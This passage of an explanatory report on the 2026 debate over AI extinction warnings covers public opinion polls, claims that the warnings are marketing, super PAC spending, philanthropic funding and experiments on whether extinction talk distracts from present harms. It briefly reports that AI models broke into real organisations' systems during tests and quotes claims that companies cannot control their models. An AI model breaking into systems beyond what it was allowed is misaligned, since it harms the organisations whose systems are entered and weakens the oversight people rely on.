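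The evidence from inside the companies is mostly testimony. Marks, the Anthropic researcher who wrote that more senior staff tend to be more concerned, added that many employees of AI developers "desperately want to slow down" but carry on because of commercial incentives and the belief that less responsible developers would otherwise get there first. Joe Benton, another safety researcher at Anthropic, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". But Marks, Benton and Hubinger all work on safety, and people tend to choose that work because the danger worries them. The 1,100 signatures in July are better evidence of how widespread the concern is, but signing a letter about the pace of development doesn't show what probability the signatory had in mind.

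The *Journal* also quoted Sean Byrnes, an investor and executive coach, who had talked to a dozen or so chief executives at an event that week and found that none took the threat to humanity seriously. Byrnes thought they saw too many of AI's mistakes up close to be worried. They ran young technology companies, which mostly buy AI rather than build the most powerful models, and a dozen people at one event is a small sample. A survey that counted them as "industry experts" would find less alarm than one limited to people who train the most powerful models, and both results could be correct.

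Experts and the public also differ widely on how AI will affect employment, the economy and health care, according to Stanford HAI. Anthropic surveyed its own staff and the public in August and published the results in October. Of the employees who responded, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do.

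Most of the public does not expect AI to match a Nobel laureate within about four years, yet in the September polls most people saw at least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity. These beliefs are compatible, because AI might destroy humanity later, or might do so with lesser abilities if terrorists used it or it controlled weapons. But Hubinger's fear rests on the forecast that AI will soon be far more capable than people, and many of the Americans who share that fear do not seem to expect this. Their fear may come from distrust of AI companies, since 74% of respondents told Quinnipiac that they had little or no trust in those companies' leaders.

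### Whether the effect lasted, and whether it reached the ballot box

Before September, most Americans who believed that AI might end humanity gave the issue little priority. In *The Argument*'s early-summer survey, 27% of voters thought extinction from AI was likely, but only 6% of all voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. More than nine in ten of those who thought extinction was likely did not name AI.

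Jain concludes that these voters "don't care", but some may have given "likely" as a loose answer to an unfamiliar question. Others may believe it but think their vote can't change it, whereas a candidate can at least promise to lower the price of petrol. Because respondents could list only two issues, AI also had to compete with problems that people face every week. This is the clearest example so far of the difference between belief and salience. It suggests that the warnings had more room to make people think about AI often than to increase the number who feared it, because nearly everyone who would express fear in a poll already did, while far fewer had AI on their minds day to day.

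There is good evidence that the public paid more attention to AI risk in the week after Coxon's post. Representative Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey told the *Journal* that two parents had approached him at a school hockey game to ask about AI. Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour and normally relies on grants, received several individual donations in two days, including one of $40,000. Half the customers of a company that sells compliance software raised worries about AI on calls that week. But Patrece Lucas, a counsellor in Detroit who sent friends a clip of Coxon on CNN, said that some agreed but others "think I’m the weird friend".

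The evidence that the effect lasted is much weaker. A month after the post, Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reported a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, in which about eight in ten also wanted humans to keep control of AI. The 64% is lower than the 71% in YouGov's May poll, but different pollsters asked the two questions, so the gap doesn't show that concern fell. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that the September warnings left the public far more anxious about the pace of AI. The best test would be for *The Argument* to repeat its two questions in the same words, which would show separately whether more voters expect extinction and whether more of them put AI near the top of their list.

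AI was an issue in the campaign for the November midterm elections. Pew reported in mid-September that candidates in both parties were debating data centres, regulation and jobs. This does not mean that voters would choose a candidate because of extinction risk. To vote on an issue, people have to care about it more than about most other things and believe that one side would handle it better. Very few voters cared that much in June. It also looks doubtful that they trusted one side more, since Americans told the Associated Press and NORC in October that they had little confidence in either party to manage AI. Some of the politicians who wanted tougher action came from opposite ends of politics. In the week of Politico's poll, Sanders and Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon headlined the same forum in Washington, so a voter alarmed by Coxon could not simply pick a party. Politico saw the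 start of a realignment against the technology industry, but its evidence was the poll, which measured opinions about AI and not how anyone would vote.

The warnings may have affected politicians more than voters. Gottheimer had already introduced bills on AI oversight, and he took the sudden questions from constituents as a sign that public worry had crossed a threshold. The polls suggest that most of this worry already existed in the spring. Politicians could have seen it in Quinnipiac's March results, or in Pew's from any year since 2023, but poll results are easier to ignore than a parent asking questions at a hockey game. If September leads to lasting rules, it may be because a burst of attention made lawmakers notice an opinion the public already held. That would also fit the stage of Downs's cycle in which institutions founded at the peak of public interest outlast it, although voluntary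 commitments like those of 29 September are easier to abandon than a new agency would be.

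## Whether AI companies' warnings are marketing, and who pays for the messages

Some critics of the September warnings think AI companies frighten people to look powerful. Others think activists and their donors staged Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic to win tighter regulation. The evidence that people helped Coxon promote the warning is fairly good, but there is little evidence that Anthropic wanted anyone to make it.

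### Why a company might want to frighten people

The marketing argument has three premises:

1. A company that calls its technology dangerous is also telling people that it is powerful.
2. Investors and customers pay more for powerful technology, so fear raises the company's value.
3. The warnings tend to come when publicity is worth most, such as after a rival's launch or before a sale of shares.

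If all three are true, the companies' interest in money might explain the warnings better than sincere belief does.

The first premise fits some dangers better than others. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it presented as dangerously good at hacking. A model that can break into computers can also find the flaws in a customer's own systems, so warning about that ability also advertises the model. Such a warning can still be true. Claude models later got into real organisations' systems during tests, so the ability was real. But Coxon warned about losing control of AI, and few businesses want to buy a program that might stop following instructions.

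The timing of Coxon's post is weak evidence that it was marketing. Coxon posted after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and while Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public, so the post could look like an attempt to take attention back from a rival. But AI companies release models so often that most dates fall soon after a launch. If they made 24 major releases a year on random dates, a post on any given day would have about a 60% chance of coming within two weeks after one. Timing would be good evidence only if someone showed that warnings cluster around launches more than chance would produce.

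The share offering is a more believable motive, but the warning may have hurt the offering. The Information's *Why An Anthropic Researcher’s Terminator-Style Warning Caught Fire* says the post could complicate it. Investors impressed by AI's power might bid more, while those who expect Congress to restrict AI might bid less, and outsiders can't easily tell which effect was larger.

### Reasons to think the warnings are sincere

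In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI was founded, Sam Altman wrote in a blog post that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He can't have invented that belief to sell ChatGPT, though people can sincerely believe something and still notice that repeating it is good for business.

Constantin reports that Coxon also gave up shares by leaving Anthropic after roughly four months, two months before they would have vested, and that he told Axios he no longer had anything to gain from a higher valuation. Townhall's *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher* (2026), a hostile account, relays a claim that he had worked there for less than two months. If so, he sacrificed less, but he still left without any Anthropic shares. RedState's *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped*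 (2026) adds that he still holds shares in OpenAI, which gives him a financial interest in the industry he criticises. His resignation is good evidence that he believes his warning, but it doesn't show that the warning is correct.

Coxon's later statements were mostly bad publicity for Anthropic. He accused its leaders of doing much to provoke the race to build AI that can improve itself, according to 凤凰网's *因“末日警告”走红 前研究员批评Anthropic* (2026), a Chinese report that cites Business Insider. He also said that OpenAI had dropped products such as Sora because Anthropic was pushing so hard, which could, at a stretch, be read as praise. In October he suggested a measure that would bind both of his former employers, telling New York City Council members that the companies were being "extremely reckless" and that "maybe we need some kind of slowdown", according to The Korea Times' *'Reckless' AI firms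 can't control models, says whistleblower* (2026).

In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, the blogger Zvi points out that the companies discourage their staff from talking about extinction, mostly through cultural pressure. If the companies wanted to spread fear, they would not do this, and worried employees would not keep resigning to speak. This is a good argument, but the pressure can't be very strong everywhere, because Evan Hubinger endorsed Coxon's warning 83 minutes after it appeared, while still working at Anthropic. In *Follow the Power*, the writer amuse uses this detail to support the opposite view.

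Fox News' *AI extinction warnings dominate headlines after ex-Anthropic employee’s viral post* (2026) raises the objection that the companies could stop on their own if they are so worried. Dario Amodei told CNN that if Anthropic moved too slowly, the wrong people would end up in control of the technology. That is a coherent reason for a frightened person to keep building AI, but an executive who only wanted to keep building would say the same thing, so the answer does little to show whether Amodei is sincere.

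### When a speaker's motive matters

Motive matters most when readers have to take someone's word, as with Coxon's account of what colleagues privately fear. The forecast depends on arguments about AI that anyone can examine, whatever Coxon's motives.

Coxon added little to those arguments. Forlini (2026) complained in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all* that the post was vague and gave no proof, such as emails or specific cases in which executives had disregarded a warning. When *Wired* asked whether Anthropic was cutting corners, Coxon said, "No, not yet." On amuse's reading, the press therefore treated a forecast as a disclosure of wrongdoing. This is a better criticism of the coverage than any claim about Coxon's motives, because it would hold even if he were sincere and had received no help.

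### Who helped Coxon

Trump's adviser David Sacks argued that there was coordination, and amuse expands on his argument. The *Wall Street Journal* published its story at 7:46 p.m. on 8 September, and Coxon posted at 8:04. Within 15 minutes, three professional advocates had shared the post with their own comments: Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project.

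The case also rests on grants and investments. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a philanthropy associated with the investor Jaan Tallinn, lists 2025 grant recommendations of $516,000 for Encode AI and more than $2 million for the AI Futures Project. Tallinn also led a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021. Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz took part in that investment, and according to Townhall, his foundation Good Ventures gave Coxon a $20,000 scholarship in 2022. But amuse concedes that no document shows Tallinn directing a post, and Townhall concedes that the connections do not necessarily disprove what Coxon said.

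The *Journal*'s story does show that Coxon had briefed a reporter in advance, as people who want press coverage usually do. The quick reposts are weaker evidence, because the story was online 18 minutes before the post, and people who follow AI for a living could already have been looking for the post.

Coxon's denials are a bigger problem for him. On 9 September Bret Baier of Fox News asked whether he had worked with any third parties on "this whistleblowing and coming out", and he answered, "Not at all." Two weeks later the news site Pirate Wires reported that the communications firm DEY. Ideas + Influence had been working with him. Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'* says Pirate Wires relied on two people familiar with the matter and an email in which the firm tried to book him for an interview on the day he spoke to Baier. Neither Coxon nor the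 firm responded to its questions.

He gave the *Washington Post* a narrower denial, saying he had not worked with any organisations to promote the announcement before posting it. Althouse (2026) quotes and picks apart this denial in *I'm real and these are my real beliefs*. According to RedState, he also told the *Post* that he had gathered about ten people in a group chat to help spread the announcement. If Pirate Wires is right, his answer to Baier was false or at least very misleading. His answer to the *Post* could still be true, because the email dates from the day after the resignation.

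DEY.'s involvement does not tell us much about whose cause it was serving, because the firm's clients have included both Eliezer Yudkowsky and Timnit Gebru, who are on opposite sides of the extinction debate. A firm and ten friends also cannot produce more than 100 million views in a day by themselves. Obsolete's *OpenAI Says It’s Not Responsible for the Leading the Future Super PAC* argues that if paid campaigns could do that, the AI industry would have a much better image. The helpers may have started the message spreading, but a great many other people then had to find it worth sharing.

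Even proof that advocates coordinated the release would not support the marketing argument. Slower development would probably lower the value of any Anthropic shares Tallinn and Moskovitz still hold, unless the law slowed Anthropic's rivals more.

### Two networks in the midterm elections

Two networks of super PACs (committees that can raise unlimited sums to support or oppose candidates) spent heavily to influence AI policy through the November 2026 elections. Leading the Future (2025) says it backs candidates who favour a "consistent national regulatory framework for AI". Its opponents see it as an attempt to keep the rules weak and stop states from writing their own. Public First started a few months later to counter it. The fund-raising figures below come from Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. The spending figures and results come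 from Bloomberg's reporting in NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal rules | Stricter oversight of AI |
| Best-known donors | OpenAI's president Greg Brockman; the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei |
| Raised | $125 million | $80 million, half of it from Anthropic |
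| Spent on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates elected | 41 of 48, with two races uncalled | 10 of 17 |

The side that wants more regulation therefore seems to have spent more, and this doesn't depend on Public First's own figures. UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections* cites CNBC's count of federal filings up to 20 October, which comes to about $34 million for Leading the Future and $39 million for groups that favour stronger safeguards.

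Anthropic's share of the money gives some support to people who suspect it of buying rules that suit it, but the donation is also consistent with the company simply thinking the rules were needed. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave its millions to a nonprofit associated with Public First on the condition that none of the money be spent on elections. That condition matters less than it sounds, because if Anthropic pays for a group's other work, the group can spend more of its other donors' money on campaigns.

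OpenAI says Brockman and his wife gave their $25 million in a personal capacity and the company has no say in what Leading the Future does. A Washington policy strategist quoted in Obsolete says congressional offices still treat the network's wishes as OpenAI's. Brockman cancelled a second gift of $25 million after many OpenAI employees objected.

Super PACs have to name their donors in federal filings, but the networks also include nonprofits. HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026) explains that Leading the Future's nonprofit arm, Build American AI, can run issue advertisements without disclosing who paid for them. It adds that the campaign for tougher rules has its own transparency problem. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises a further finding by Sledge that Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created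 Delaware corporations. A watchdog says this breaks the disclosure rules, and the network did not respond to Sledge's request for comment.

### Paid posts that look like opinions

Paid influencer posts can be harder to recognize as advertising than television commercials. In May 2026 the journalist Taylor Lorenz reported in *Wired* that marketing agencies working for Build American AI were offering influencers deals such as $5,000 per TikTok video to present China's progress in AI as a threat to Americans. Lorenz, who covers influencer marketing, had received the offer herself.

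Lorenz and Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an industry watchdog, also connected Build American AI to two X accounts that seemed to oppose each other. One, "Doomers are dumb", mocked people who fear AI. The other, "John Doomer", claimed that an AI apocalypse was less than 12 months away and posted a picture of an assault rifle. If the connection is right, an account tied to the industry's supporters posted some of the most extreme rhetoric against AI. Separately, Johnston caught Build American AI paying a contractor that used AI "journalists" to attack the industry's critics. Leading the Future said that a vendor had used the service without its knowledge and that it had ended the contract.

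Disclosure is weakest for paid influencers. A campaign has to report what it pays a consulting firm, but the Federal Election Commission's rules do not require influencers to disclose paid political work, according to IBTimes UK's *MAGA Influencers Allegedly Use Secret Group Chats Named After Trump Shooting* (2026), an article about a different campaign. Viewers who see 20 people worry about Chinese AI may reasonably take them for 20 independent opinions. Kuran and Sunstein's availability cascades work the same way, except that here someone would be paying the first few people to speak.

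### Grants for AI journalism

Philanthropists pay for reporting on AI, too. In October 2026 the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism announced $10 million in grants for newsrooms. The first two grants gave NPR, the American public radio network, $250,000 for a reporting team and $480,000 for *Machine Gods*, a podcast that Kevin Roose and Casey Newton make with NPR. Tarbell's main funder is Coefficient Giving, the philanthropy that Moskovitz built with his wife, Cari Tuna. Freedom Bunker's *Follow The Money* (2026), a hostile article, describes this funding as a way for Moskovitz, an early Anthropic investor, to pay for attacks on people who disagree with him.

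Its main example is Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, who has argued against a broad slowdown of AI. In November *Transformer*, Tarbell's own publication, called on Huang to resign over misleading statements about a relationship that the *Wall Street Journal* had linked to Chinese intelligence. Five of the first 11 episodes of *Machine Gods* covered the story. Huang resigned, but the *Journal* later walked back key parts of its reporting and Nvidia's board reinstated him.

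The coverage may have been overheated, but there is no evidence that the funder asked for it. Tarbell announced the grants about a month before the episodes, so it can't have awarded them to pay for this story. A scandal at the company that supplies most of the industry's chips would have filled almost any AI podcast that month. A fairer test of the funding's influence would compare *Machine Gods* with similar programmes that take no such money.

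*Transformer* names Coefficient Giving as its main funder on its ethics page and promises a disclosure whenever it reports on its funders. Its article about Huang carried no disclosure because Nvidia isn't a funder. The promise doesn't cover stories about people who oppose what the funders want, which is the kind of story that prompted this complaint. On *Machine Gods*, Newton told listeners that a guest advised Anthropic and that Newton's own fiancé worked there.

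These disclosures help an audience judge a particular story, but they do less to address how funding affects which subjects get covered. A grant for AI journalism produces more AI journalism, even if the donor never speaks to an editor. The added coverage alone could make AI seem more important to the public, an effect known as agenda setting.

### Whether the money changed anyone's mind

Election results are a poor measure of persuasion. Leading the Future's candidates won more often, but it backed many in safe seats who would have won without its help. By Sledge's count, only 5% of the AI committees' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. Candidates can also disagree with the groups that back them. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, Florida's next governor, who then supported state AI rules that the group's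 funders oppose.

The most expensive contest was a Democratic primary in New York in which Alex Bores, who wrote the state's AI safety law, lost by 39% to 35%. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Bores, and Public First spent $15 million in support. The $15 million was not enough to win, but Bores might have done worse without it. Bores said afterwards that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI". If so, it had an agenda-setting effect that Leading the Future is unlikely to have wanted.

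In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. Leading the Future hadn't won the public over, but the poll can't show what voters would have thought without its advertisements. Nor does the poll show that Public First changed voters' minds, since most Americans were already uneasy about AI in the spring. Zvi reports that the pollster David Shor found AI's importance to voters rose as much in a single week around the time of the September warnings as in the whole previous year, though it still ranked only 22nd of 39 issues. A news story as large as those warnings would outweigh the effect of most advertising.

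Researchers could get closer to an answer by asking people the same questions about AI before and after a campaign in two similar districts, one that saw millions of dollars' worth of advertisements and one that saw few. They would also need to check what the advertisements were about. Obsolete reports that an earlier crypto-industry super PAC, which was a model for Leading the Future, never mentioned crypto in its attacks on candidates. An AI committee that copied this approach could defeat a candidate without changing voters' views of AI.

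## Whether talk of extinction draws concern away from present harms

The distraction claim is that warnings about extinction draw attention away from the harm AI already does. The editors of *Nature* took this view in a June 2023 editorial, urging people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* quotes and criticises the editorial. The claim is true only if present harms get less attention than they would have if nobody had mentioned extinction. Showing that they get little attention isn't enough, because they might have got even less without the warnings.

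People who say that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms may mean the public's concern, press coverage, research funding or lawmakers' time. Joy Buolamwini, whose Algorithmic Justice League campaigns against biased AI, was referring to the last two in October 2023 when she said that putting hypothetical harms first "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention". A voter can keep worrying about fraud while a foundation moves its grants elsewhere, so evidence about one kind of attention doesn't show what is happening to the others.

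### What people say after reading about extinction

The best evidence on the public's concern comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), by Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 different people: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

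The researchers assigned participants to one of four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with a few lines of text. One group's headlines presented AI as a catastrophic threat, another's as a source of present problems such as discrimination and misinformation, and the third's as a benefit. The fourth group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in content but not in style.

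Participants then rated AI's capability of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how significant the impact would be. In the February study, they rated only capability. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question mixed up likelihood and impact, so they asked about those two separately in May and about all three in June. The table gives the effect of reading the catastrophic headlines.

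| What participants rated | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing existential risks (1 to 5) | +0.28* | | +0.25* |
| The same (1 to 10) | | | +0.31 |
| AI's capability of causing present harms (1 to 5) | +0.18* | | +0.12 |
| The same (1 to 10) | | | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of present harms (1 to 10) | | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms (1 to 10) | | −0.42 | +0.11 |

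An asterisk marks an effect that stayed statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for the number of tests. They had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many, chance alone would make three or four look significant at the usual 5% level.

Six of the seven estimates for present harms are positive, so if anything the catastrophic headlines made people slightly more worried about these harms too. The exception is the drop of 0.42 in May, which narrowly missed significance after the adjustment. The June study was larger and had each participant rate every statement instead of one picked at random. It found a small rise, so the drop was more likely due to chance. But June was not a full repeat of May, because half of the May sample was British and the June sample was all American.

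In June, participants in every group rated present harms as more likely than existential ones, but rated their impact about the same. That is odd if they took the question literally, since hardly anything could have a greater impact than human extinction. Many were probably expressing how seriously they took each subject.

The experiments have limits. Participants saw five headlines once and reported their opinions, all in 2024, two years before the break-ins and warnings of 2026. The headlines also had a small effect on the belief they were meant to change, raising it by 0.28 points, or 7% of the range of a five-point scale. Any distraction caused by so small a change might be too small to detect.

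Another problem is that people have limited attention but can give any number of risks a high rating. A participant can rate both extinction and deepfakes 8 out of 10, then think only about extinction afterwards. The experiments therefore tested what participants believed more directly than what held their attention, although distraction is mainly a matter of attention. The first two studies did include a ranking question, which forces a choice, but the effects in the table come from separate ratings. Hoes put the result more cautiously in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* than in the article's title. She said that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems".

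A smaller American experiment gave participants much more to read. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026), 97 people read excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks and answered questions before and after. After reading, they thought worse of AI's effect on society and had less faith in safety testing, but their views on whether AI would replace human workers did not change. The data were about seven times as probable if the reading had no effect on those views as if it had one. This is only a loose test of distraction, because the questions were mainly about how well AI would do the work of doctors and teachers, not whether people worried about losing their jobs.

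The same experiment is a better test of Timnit Gebru's argument that humanlike language shifts blame from companies to their programs. After reading about catastrophe, participants described a chatbot in more human terms but held developers about as responsible for harm as before. The other 718 participants read neutral articles about AI, some with humanlike language and some without, and the wording made no meaningful difference to whom they blamed. Hou and colleagues caution that years of exposure to such language might still have an effect, even though a single sitting did not.

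### Space in the press and lawmakers' time

Until late 2024, the news covered extinction too little to displace much other coverage. In the 27-country count of articles, 7.2% of those describing a negative effect of AI mentioned an existential risk. Even if each of these had replaced an article about another risk, coverage of other risks would have been at most about 8% larger without them.

AI as a whole may be crowding out other subjects. Blake Richards and three co-authors suggested in 2023 that a society tends to fix on one thing at a time, because attention is limited and people take cues from one another about where to direct it. They worried that concern about extinction from AI would displace concern about climate change, pandemics and nuclear war. Simon (2026), in *AI coverage 1, Climate coverage 0*, compared mentions of AI and climate change in more than 1,600 English-language outlets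 from January 2025 to June 2026. AI stayed at around 10% of coverage, far ahead of climate change. Most mentions of AI probably had nothing to do with extinction, so Gebru's side and the people warning about extinction both benefit from any attention AI took from climate change.

Google searches are another rough measure of attention. In late 2023 a blogger who works in AI governance examined searches before, during and after that spring's warnings about extinction. Search interest in most critics of present harms, and in the organisations they run, held steady or rose. The blogger also built a statistical model to separate the effect of interest in extinction from that of interest in AI generally. When searches about extinction rose by one standard deviation (a typical fluctuation), searches for the Algorithmic Justice League rose by 0.3 standard deviations and searches for "copyright" fell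 by the same amount. Most other effects were too small to distinguish from zero.

The blogger admitted that the model left out other influences and called the evidence weak. They also said they were closer to the people who worry about extinction, and they wrote for effective altruists, many of whom share that worry and would be glad to hear that it does no damage. Someone with the opposite sympathies might have chosen different search terms or made more of the fall in searches for "copyright", though none of this makes the numbers wrong.

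Governments also kept working on present harms after the warnings of 2023. President Biden's executive order that October dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs, and Buolamwini called it "quite comprehensive". The British government's AI Safety Summit, held a few days later, fits the distraction claim better. Three of its four discussions of risk concerned subjects related to extinction, and the fourth covered both democracy and civil rights. The organisers said other international bodies and national governments were better placed to handle present harms, which is a reasonable division of labour if they do so. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, cited in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), argue that influential governance agendas can instead obscure documented harms.

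American state legislators introduced 634 bills about AI in 2024 and 1,208 in 2025, and the number that became law rose from 99 to 144, according to *2025 State of State AI Policy*. The most common subject in 2026 was companion chatbots, programs that people talk to as friends or partners. Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026) reports that 14 states passed laws on these or similar products, eight of them under full Republican control and six under full Democratic control. *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), by Engine, a group that lobbies for start-ups, counts close to 100 chatbot bills in 34 states, far more than for any other kind of AI.

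States also considered separate bills on AI in health care, employment and pricing, according to IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* (2026). In the same year Illinois passed a law requiring outside audits of the most advanced models from 2028, so legislators made time for both kinds of danger. Bill counts are a crude measure, since a legislator can introduce a bill without spending much time on it. The counts also predate September 2026, and the 2027 legislative sessions will provide the first good evidence of whether that month's warnings led legislators to give chatbots and hiring software lower priority.

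### Where the money goes

The figures on research money are much more lopsided. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to AI safety research, security and recruitment into the field. The funder expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) adds the expected totals of 12 other funders, which brings the 2026 figure to about $1.8 billion, up from less than $600 million the year before. Manifund, which itself makes grants in the field, warns that many of its figures are guesses and that it counts some of the money twice. Not all of the money is for preventing extinction. The OpenAI Foundation accounts for $250 million of it, and its programme includes AI's effects on young people.

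The largest pledge on the other side comes from ten American foundations, including Ford, MacArthur and Mozilla. The MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* announced that they would give $500 million over five years for work on democracy, labour, education, culture and security. That averages $100 million a year, about a tenth of what Coefficient Giving alone expects to commit in 2026. The first shared grants, described in the Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*, included $500,000 each for DAIR (Gebru's institute) and the AI Now Institute.

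A gap this wide doesn't show that one cause took money from the other. There is little reason to think that Coefficient Giving's donors would otherwise have given the money to DAIR. Foundations that already supported work on present harms gave more after the warnings of 2023. In 2021, Ford granted DAIR $1 million over three years, and in August 2023 it granted $1.1 million over two. Its support for the Algorithmic Justice League rose from $570,000 over five years to $1.33 million over three.

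Funding for work on extinction risk could still draw skilled people away from work on present harms. Coefficient Giving encourages the groups it funds to offer higher salaries so that they can compete for top talent. A young computer scientist who might have studied bias in lending software now has a better-paid alternative, even if no grant for studying bias has shrunk. Researchers could check this by comparing what graduates of the leading programmes worked on before and after the money arrived.

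Gebru's allies Alex Hanna and Emily Bender also complained in Scientific American in 2023 that too many publications about AI came from companies' own laboratories or from academics with industry funding. Foundation grants can't settle that complaint, because the companies decide what their laboratories study.

### Which messages move people

Campaigners who fear extinction also have a reason to care about present harms, because people may be more willing to act on them. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested this for the Seismic Foundation, which wants more public pressure for AI regulation. It surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025 to find out which of 18 short messages, three on each of six themes, would lead people to do something, such as sign a petition or contact a representative. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking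 the most and least compelling of four messages.

Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children and then weapons of mass destruction. Messages about mental health and inequality scored lower, and those about extinction scored lowest. Extinction ranked last or second to last in most groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

Trippenbach and colleagues give three reasons. People avoid reminders of their own death and defend themselves against them, an idea psychologists call terror management theory. People also underestimate exponential growth, so forecasts of rapid progress in AI feel unrealistic. Finally, people engage more easily with things they can connect to their own lives, which is hard to do with a takeover by machines. All three reasons come from research on other subjects, and the researchers acknowledge having no direct experimental evidence for them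 in the case of AI.

Their method ranks messages against one another, so a message can come last and still persuade many people. Three messages per theme is also very few. Mental health scored low mostly because of one line about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real, and without it the theme would have scored about average. A different line about extinction, or a different speaker, might also have done better. The winning theme had a weakness too, since people in focus groups cared a great deal about their jobs but tended to think that retraining was up to them and rarely saw it as a political issue.

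Eleven months later, Jacob Coxon's warning that AI could kill everyone spread further than any other message about AI risk. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people avoid the subject of death, since many went on to read more about it. Trippenbach and colleagues had expected a bold message about extinction to catch people's attention, but they thought most people would then dismiss it. The polls after Coxon's post partly fit that forecast, because answers to the one question that pollsters certainly repeated hardly changed. But voters rated AI as more important that week, an effect that Trippenbach and colleagues thought talk of extinction could not have.

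The survey also differed from the events of September. It was meant to find out what would make people sign or write something, which takes more effort than sharing a post. A resignation and recent break-ins by AI models also gave Coxon's message a backstory, while the survey showed people sentences of similar length without one.

People who hear a longer argument about extinction can change their minds. In March 2026 Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard, followed by about 50 minutes of discussion in which the physicist Greg Kestin raised objections. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers that 89 people gave before and after the event. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment, if AI companies continue largely unimpeded, rose from about 50% to about 70%. Among the 15 people who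 knew little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Among the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it.

The result is a poor guide to the general public because these people had chosen to attend a talk based on Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, there was no comparison group, and one of the researchers was the speaker. But it does suggest that the subject of death is not a barrier for people willing to spend an hour on it, and that what they already know makes a difference.

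Trippenbach and colleagues still want to prevent extinction, but they would campaign on jobs and children to win safety testing, audits and liability rules that would also guard against catastrophe. They concede that legislators might pass only shallow measures, such as age limits for chatbots. Under this plan the two causes help each other, although a campaigner who cares about biased lending for its own sake might dislike being used to advance someone else's goal.

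### How much of the distraction claim survives

The claim has the least support when it is about the public's concern. The experiments found no reliable fall in worry about present harms, and anger about data centres and fear of extinction both grew in the run-up to the 2026 midterm elections. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist and well-known critic of AI hype, has said publicly that he was wrong to think talk of extinction distracts from present harms. He changed his mind before Hoes and Gilardi published, partly because campaigners on present harms and on extinction had benefited from each other's policy work.

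The claim that talk of extinction reduces press coverage of present harms fails up to October 2024 and remains open after that. Coxon's warning may well have pushed other AI stories off front pages for some weeks. A count of articles from September and October 2026 would show whether the number about fraud and bias fell, or only their share of coverage. In the United States, where laws on present harms multiplied, the evidence is mostly against the claim that talk of extinction takes lawmakers' time away from those harms. But the British summit shows that an agenda built around catastrophe can leave other harms with only a small part of a meeting.

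The claim that talk of extinction draws concern away from present harms remains most plausible for research funding. Work on present harms gets a small and probably shrinking share of philanthropic spending on AI, and the larger sums for extinction risk may be attracting people who would otherwise have worked on present harms. But funding for present harms has also grown, and nobody has identified a grant that moved from one cause to the other.

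Some people who call extinction a distraction would object to the money spent on preventing it even if that spending had taken nothing from other causes. Spending $1 billion a year is far too much if the chance of extinction is negligible and very little if the chance is 10%. This disagreement is about the size of the risk, so measuring which causes lost attention to which others won't resolve it.

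## The claim that each chatbot prompt uses a bottle of water

The best-known claim about AI's environmental impact is that a chatbot uses a bottle of water for every prompt. For an ordinary text prompt, this is false. A small bottle holds 500 ml, while recent estimates range from about a quarter of a millilitre to 45 ml, depending on the model and on which water the estimate counts. The claim came from a university researcher's calculation in a leading newspaper, and the researcher now says that it should not be used to describe today's chatbots.

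### From a research paper to a bottle per email

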